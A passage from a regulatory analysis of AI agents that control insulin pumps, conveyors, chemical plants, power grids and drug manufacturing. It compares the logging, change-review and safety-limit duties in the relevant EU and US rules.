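| Automatic control of a patient's condition | The special controls for glycemic controllers and pumps | FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, and the standard IEC 60601-1-10 |
| Planned software changes | A statute that lets FDA approve a change plan in advance | FDA's guidance on what a plan for AI software should contain |
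| Cybersecurity | A statute that requires a plan for handling vulnerabilities, security updates and a list of software components | FDA's guidance on controls such as authentication and security logs |
| Medical AI in the EU | The AI Act and the MDR | The answers from MDCG |

The closed-loop guidance covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. It recommends planning a fallback mode and considering whether users will pay less attention, or lose skills, once the device takes over.

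IEC 60601-1-10 is an international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers. In an insulin system, the controller adjusts the infusion rate to control glucose. The manufacturer has to specify how glucose should respond, which disturbances the system must handle (such as meals, exercise or a leak), what limits apply to the infusion rate and when the fallback takes over. It then tests the controller against this specification.

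Specifying the response is harder for a language model than for a fixed algorithm. A fixed algorithm gives the same dose whenever its inputs and stored state are the same, so engineers can calculate how far glucose will overshoot after a meal. A language model may give different doses for two descriptions of the same meal. The company could test thousands of variations, but it would have only a sample of the agent's behaviour, not an equation for it. The gate's limits would still be exact, so it makes sense to base as much of the safety argument on them as possible.

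FDA has discussed generative AI in medical devices at meetings of its digital health advisory committee, but these discussions create no rules for dosing agents. In January 2026, FDA revised its clinical decision support guidance, which concerns an exemption for software that helps health professionals make their own decisions. That does not describe an agent that commands a pump.

### Replacing the algorithm

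The company could not install the agent in its existing pumps as a routine update. In the EU, the notified body must approve changes that could affect a class III device's safety or performance. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA.

The usual US route is a 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The definition of a glycemic controller covers any device that automatically calculates doses and commands a pump, whatever software it uses. But under a 510(k), new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and an agent that interprets free text probably would. The company might then need a De Novo request, the route for new types of device with moderate risk. Control-IQ took this route in 2019, and FDA decided in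 about five months. If special controls could not make the agent acceptably safe, it would remain in class III and need full premarket approval.

Under either route, the company could not rely on the gate alone, because dose limits do not catch a wrong diagnosis like the one in E04. The clinical study would have to test the agent, gate and pump together.

Under the Omnibus, the company also needs a written agreement with its language model supplier that covers the information and technical access required for compliance. The agreement should also guarantee access to the exact model version that made a decision, because investigators need it to rerun that decision.

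If the first pump with the agent reaches the EU market before August 2, 2028, the company can keep selling the same design without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, though the MDR still applies in full. A significant design change after that date ends the exemption. Pumps intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must meet those duties by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

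This exemption gives a company a reason to keep an old model, even when a newer one makes fewer mistakes. In the United States, a company can update the agent under a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass and their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and later changes that follow it need no new submission. Such a plan suits a small adjustment, such as retraining the agent to recognize leaks, better than a switch to a model that did not exist when the company wrote the plan. If the supplier withdraws the original model in 2029, the company may need new reviews in both markets to replace it.

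## Legal duties for machinery, process plants and drug factories

Regulators approve an insulin pump before anyone uses it, so most of the legal work falls on the company that sells it. In industry, the duties are spread more widely. A conveyor's manufacturer has to meet product law, and a factory that later connects an agent to the conveyor has duties as an employer. Chemical plants, power grids and drug factories have further rules. Most of these rules are older than language models and don't mention them, so a company has to work out how laws about machines, procedures and people apply to an agent.

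### Starting and stopping a machine

On January 20, 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Some notices give the wrong date, including Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, a Cypriot news report that gives January 14. IBF Solutions explains that the EU corrected several miscalculated dates in July 2023.

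The Regulation's Annex III sets requirements for control systems. Several would affect an agent that restarts a conveyor.

| Requirement | Consequence for the conveyor |
|---|---|
| A restart needs a deliberate action on a control device, unless the machine is in automatic mode and the restart creates no hazard | The agent may restart the belt only if the machine's own safeguards keep people out of danger |
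| The stop control has priority over the start controls | A RESUME command can never override an operator's stop |
| Losing or regaining the network connection must not create a hazard | A RESUME that was waiting when the connection dropped must not start the belt when it returns |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings where this could create a hazard | The agent cannot relax an interlock |

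Control systems must also withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to cause a hazard. XAIR, the factory gate that D'Agati and colleagues tested, does not authenticate the sources of the commands it receives, so a manufacturer using it would need other protection against intruders.

The Regulation can apply to a gate itself, because its definition of a safety component includes software sold separately to perform a safety function and whose failure would endanger people. A company that sells a gate to protect workers from a moving belt would probably have to certify it. A gate that only prevents wasted parts would not be a safety component.

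Conveyors that reached the market under the old directive before January 20, 2027 can stay on sale. Adding an agent to one could still bring it under the new rules if the addition is a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety controls. Politis reports that, according to Cyprus's labour inspectorate, whoever makes such a change counts as the manufacturer and must repeat the certification.

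An agent that only requests restarts, with the existing interlocks still in place, probably doesn't meet this test. Letting the agent run the belt faster might meet it, because a faster belt takes longer to stop. The existing sensors could then detect a worker's hand too late, and the factory would need new protection.

### Self-evolving behaviour

Manufacturers must get an independent assessment of any safety function that uses machine learning and has what the Regulation calls "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If the function is built into a larger machine, the assessment covers only that function.

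The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, a camera system that stops a conveyor belt when it detects a person is self-evolving only if it keeps learning after the sale. On a wider reading, it is self-evolving because its behaviour came from training, even if nothing changes afterwards. The difference matters for language models because most of them stay fixed between updates.

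Industry groups have asked for more time on this point. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), they want to postpone independent assessment until at least 24 months after the European Commission's guide to the law covers the subject. ETUC opposes any delay.

The question does not arise for the conveyor's planning agent if the agent performs no safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to leave the interlocks in the PLC.

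Annex III adds requirements for self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

### Records for one year and five years

The Regulation requires three kinds of record, with different retention periods.

| Record | Applies to | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of any intervention in the software or change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not | All machinery with such software | No separate period |
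| A tracing log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale | All machinery with such software | Five years after each upload |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | Machinery with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy | One year after collection |

Suppose the manufacturer updates the camera system on March 1, 2027, and the system fails to detect a worker on June 1, 2028. The data about that decision must be kept until June 1, 2029, and the record of the update until March 1, 2032. If an authority first asks in 2030, the manufacturer may be able to prove which software was running but not what it decided, and investigators would no longer have the inputs needed to rerun the decision.

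An injured worker might not be able to obtain the tracing log or the decision data. Both exist only to show a national authority, when it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the Regulation. The Regulation gives workers and unions no right to see them, although a court or another law might.

The text requires manufacturers to protect software and data that are critical to the machine's compliance against accidental or intentional corruption. A log whose only legal purpose is to prove compliance arguably counts as such data, so the case for protecting logs is stronger here than under Article 12 of the AI Act. The text does not require hash chains or signatures, however, and a manufacturer could meet the requirement with access controls instead. iTeh's *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes a draft European standard, prEN 50742, that covers tracing logs, evidence collection and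 cryptography. The standard may eventually clarify what protection is expected.

CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission in January to delay the rules on software evidence and the tracing log, arguing that the requirements were unclear and that standards would not arrive until late 2026. The amendments the EU adopted in July did not change the January 2027 date.

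### How the Omnibus divided the work

Those amendments are in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), described in the previous section. Before the Omnibus, AI that performed a safety function in a machine could have come under both the AI Act and machinery law in full. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B, and the laws for those products have to supply the rest.

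The Commission must therefore add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The delegated acts must apply by August 2, 2028.

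That list does not include Article 26, which requires a hospital to oversee a dosing agent and keep its logs. A factory that uses a high-risk machine will have no matching duty under the Machinery Regulation, which regulates products and the companies that supply them. The factory's duties towards workers come from workplace law.

Trade unions object to the transfer. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an ETUC opinion piece in Social Europe, describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to detect a worker and keeps no record of why. It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act, and that the transfer leaves a gap until 2028.

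The first claim is partly right. The Regulation has no comparable rules on training data, for example. But its duty to keep safety-decision data for one year is aimed at this kind of failure, if the braking system counts as self-evolving. The gap is also smaller than it sounds, because the AI Act's duties for such products would not have applied before August 2, 2028 either. The larger risk is that the delegated acts arrive late or omit something. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) likewise notes that the effect will depend on their content.

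Meanwhile, the Regulation's existing safety requirements apply from January 2027. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will then presume that their AI meets the corresponding requirements.

### Process plants and management of change

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the process safety management rule (29 CFR 1910.119) in 1992. Chemical plants must follow it if they hold listed dangerous chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or certain flammable liquids in one place. The acetone plant that OperAItor simulates makes nearly that much in an hour, so the rule would almost certainly cover a real plant like it.

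The rule requires the employer to work out the hazards, write down safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature and pressure, and explain what happens outside them. It does not list forbidden commands. An engineer who writes a gate for the plant should start from the written limits, because the employer has already had to justify them.

The rule requires records of equipment tests, hazard analyses and incidents, but not a log of every command. After an incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophic release, the employer must begin an investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years. The employer must also keep hazard analyses for the life of the process. The rule would allow the employer to delete an agent's decision log after a week, although an investigator would want it.

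The most important part for AI agents is probably management of change. Before changing a covered plant's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer has to follow a written review procedure. The only general exception is a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. For example, the employer can replace a worn pump with an identical one without a review, but not with a more powerful one.

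### Is a model update a change?

Suppose the acetone plant's agent may reduce the steam flow by up to 10% without asking anyone, and its supplier releases a new version of the model. The review procedure has to cover five matters:

- **Technical basis.** Why does the plant want the new version, and how did it perform on the plant's own fault scenarios?
- **Safety and health.** Does it miss condenser faults that the old version recognized?
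- **Operating procedures.** Do operators need different instructions for checking its proposals?
- **Duration.** Is this a two-week trial or a permanent change?
- **Authorization.** Who has to approve it?

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the new version starts work.

A plant manager could argue that none of this is necessary, because the gate still limits the agent to 10% and the hazard analysis never depended on the agent being right. On this view, the model is like an operator, and plants don't run a change review whenever a different operator comes on shift.

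This argument has some merit, but it is not enough to support the manager's conclusion. Operators have passed the plant's training, and one operator's bad habit affects one shift. A new model replaces the decision-maker on every shift at once, and it may behave normally for months before handling a rare fault differently. The new model is also hard to classify as a replacement in kind, because few plants will have a design specification for how the old one should behave. If a specification required only valid commands, almost any model would qualify.

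A non-mandatory appendix to OSHA's rule includes "computer program revisions" and changes in alarms and interlocks among equipment changes. The safest reading is that a model update needs a review, and a more thorough one if the agent can act by itself than if it only advises. A changed prompt or a new tool should be reviewed in the same way, since either can alter the agent's decisions as much as a new model can. Any change to the gate's limits should also get this review.

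Two common ways of supplying AI make this rule hard to follow. If the supplier updates a hosted model without notice, the employer cannot review the change beforehand, so the contract should guarantee a fixed version. An agent that learns continuously would change too often for each change to be reviewed separately. The rule lets employers write their own procedures, so a plant could define small updates in advance and give them a shorter review. But the rule has no equivalent of the FDA's advance approval of a change plan, and an inspector might disagree about which updates count as small.

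### Voluntary standards with legal weight

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. The safety integrity levels described earlier come from these standards. Neither is a law, so departing from them is not in itself illegal.

Technical standards gain legal weight indirectly. OSHA's rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA has accepted the US version of IEC 61511 as one such practice for safety instrumented systems. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also treats IEC 61511 as good practice. A plant may use another method, but after an accident it would have to show that the method was as good.

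These standards matter most for an agent when it could affect the safety system. IEC 61511 requires a safety impact analysis and authorization before anyone modifies a safety instrumented system. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists fault correction by artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. That recommendation is narrower than the advice from CISA and its partners to keep language models out of safety decisions, but it leads to the same division of work between the agent and the safety system.

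### Power grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. These standards become binding in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the computer systems that control the grid, with stricter duties for systems whose failure would do more damage.

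Suppose an agent in a large control centre may open a circuit breaker to relieve an overloaded power line. The main duties for a high-impact system of this kind are as follows:

| Subject | Standard | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | CIP-005-7 | Permit only connections with a documented reason, and deny all others by default |
| People's access | CIP-004-7 | Authorize access according to need, check the authorizations every quarter, and remove a departing employee's remote access within 24 hours |
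| Changes | CIP-010-4 | Record the installed software, authorize changes to it, check their effect on security, and look for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days |
| Logging | CIP-007-6 | Record successful and failed logins and detected malicious code, and raise an alert if logging fails |
| Log review | CIP-007-6 | Review a summary or sample at least every 15 days |

In September 2025, FERC proposed to approve revised versions of these standards that better suit virtual machines, so a grid operator has to check which version applies on a given date.

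The operator must keep the security event logs for at least 90 days, where this is technically feasible. It must also keep, for three years, evidence that it complied with the standards. A report showing that someone reviewed the logs can therefore remain on file years after the logs are deleted.

The access rules are written for human users. They require background checks, training, and the removal of access when someone leaves. An agent does not leave a job, so the rule about departing employees would not end its access. The operator would have to set an expiry date for the agent's rights, like the time caveat in a macaroon.

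The logging rule covers the agent's login but not its reason for opening the breaker or the data it relied on. If the agent stayed logged in and opened the wrong breaker twenty days later, the required security log might contain only the successful login. Other systems at the control centre would normally record the breaker's movement, but the operator would need the audit record described earlier to explain it.

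Updates to a hosted model could also fall outside the change rule. CIP-010-4 requires a record of the software installed on the covered system, and updating a model that runs on a supplier's server may not change that record. An operator that wants to control such updates should treat the model's version as part of the configuration, even if an auditor would not require it.

CIP-007-6 does not require tamper-evident logs, but a newer standard, CIP-015-1, requires operators to protect data from monitoring inside the control network against unauthorized deletion or modification. Its first compliance deadlines fall in 2028.

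### Audit trails in drug factories

Drug factories have the most detailed rules about changing a record. The US rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FDA issued in 1997 to let companies replace paper records and handwritten signatures with electronic ones. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time of each operator action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information.

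An audit trail in this sense is narrower than the audit record of an agent's decision. Suppose an agent sets a tablet dryer to 62°C, and someone later changes the batch record to 60°C. The audit trail has to keep both values and show who made the change and when, but it does not have to record why the agent chose 62°C.

Part 11 refers to "operator entries and actions", so it is unclear whether the agent's own entries count. A company should log them anyway, because otherwise the agent could alter a batch record and leave less evidence than a person would.

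In guidance from 2003, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some parts of the rule, including the specific requirement for audit trails. But the underlying manufacturing rules still apply. They require controls that let only authorized people change production records, and backups that are secure from alteration.

The EU's counterpart is Annex 11 to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the 2011 version, companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, keeping an audit trail of all relevant changes and deletions. They should document the reason for each change or deletion and review the trail regularly. Annex 11 is guidance, but EU law requires drug makers to follow GMP, and inspectors use the guide to judge whether they do. A stricter draft revision from July 2025 would require that audit trails stay switched on and that users cannot edit them.

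Under US rules, a drug company must keep batch records for at least one year after the batch expires, and must keep each audit trail as long as the record it covers. The EU guide requires companies to keep batch records for one year after expiry or five years after a qualified person certifies the batch, whichever is longer. If a company makes tablets with a three-year shelf life in January 2027 and a qualified person certifies them in February, the company must keep the records until January 2031 under the US rules and until February 2032 under the EU guide.

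### Annex 22 and generative models

In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 on artificial intelligence in drug manufacturing and accepted comments until October 7. The draft covers models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input.

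The draft says that generative AI and large language models should not be used for critical tasks. It allows other uses if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable. A language model could therefore draft a training document but could not set the dryer's temperature. Configuring the model to give repeatable answers would not lift this restriction, because the draft excludes language models by name as well as models with variable output.

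Even if a gate keeps the dryer between 58°C and 64°C, the model's choice of temperature can still directly affect quality. If a damp batch needs 63°C and the agent chooses 58°C, the gate will approve a temperature that spoils the tablets. A company has some basis for arguing that the model's choice is no longer critical if every temperature in that range is equally good for every batch.

For the models it allows, the draft suggests something close to default deny. If a model that classifies products has low confidence in a result, the company should consider marking the result "undecided" instead of accepting an unreliable answer. For example, a system that inspects vials by camera could send doubtful ones to a person.

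The draft is not binding, and revisions after the consultation could change its exclusion of generative models. A company should check for a final text before building such an agent or abandoning the idea.

### Comparing the five settings

The table gives the main duties for each setting. The dosing entries come from the EU and US rules in the previous section, and the AI Act's logging duties for those devices start in August 2028.

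| Setting | What must be limited or stopped | What must be logged | For how long | Who checks | Is log integrity required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing devices (EU and US) | Dangerous dosing errors; treatment must remain safe if a connection fails | EU: events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. US: commands, deliveries, alarms and faults | EU: at least six months. US: an "adequate period" | Notified bodies in the EU; the FDA in the US | Not expressly |
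| Machinery (EU) | Unexpected starts, and anything that prevents a stop | Software interventions and versions; decisions of self-evolving safety systems | Versions and interventions: five years. Decisions: one year | The manufacturer, or an independent body for self-evolving safety functions; national authorities | Critical data need protection, but the text names no method |
| Process plants (US) | Changes without a prior review; procedures must also cover departures from safe limits | Hazard analyses, equipment tests and incidents | Hazard analyses: life of the process. Incident reports: five years | The employer, through audits every three years; OSHA | No |
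| Power grids (US) | Access and software changes without authorization | Logins, failed access attempts and malicious code | Logs: 90 days. Compliance evidence: three years | NERC's regional bodies; FERC | Not for ordinary security logs; yes for internal network monitoring data under CIP-015-1 |
| Drug factories (EU and US) | Unauthorized changes to production records; the draft Annex 22 would also exclude generative models from critical uses | Who created, changed or deleted a record, and when | US: one year after expiry. EU: the same, or five years after certification if longer | The FDA; national inspectors in the EU | Yes in Part 11; the 2011 Annex 11 leaves audit trails to a risk assessment |

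These differences mostly follow from the harm each set of rules was written to prevent. A machine can crush someone's hand in less than a second, so the Machinery Regulation has detailed rules about starting and stopping. The logs it requires cannot prevent such an injury and mainly help authorities check the manufacturer's work.

Chemical disasters often begin with a change that seemed minor. In 1974, an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after workers had bypassed a reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. A review before the change might have revealed that weakness, but a log of valve commands would not have. This is why OSHA's rule places many requirements on employers before a change and few on logging commands.

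The CIP standards mainly address intruders who could cause a widespread blackout, so they focus on logins and network connections and contain little about authorized agents that make bad decisions. Ninety days of logs may be enough to trace a recent break-in, but if an intruder stays hidden for longer, the logs of the initial break-in may no longer exist.

Drug factories have the strictest rules on the integrity of records because someone who secretly changes a batch record can put patients at risk without touching the equipment. A bad medicine can look the same as a good one, and patients may take it years after it was made, when inspectors have to rely on the batch record.

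The rules for insulin pumps require safe treatment to continue after a lost connection because stopping a pump, unlike stopping a conveyor, can injure someone.
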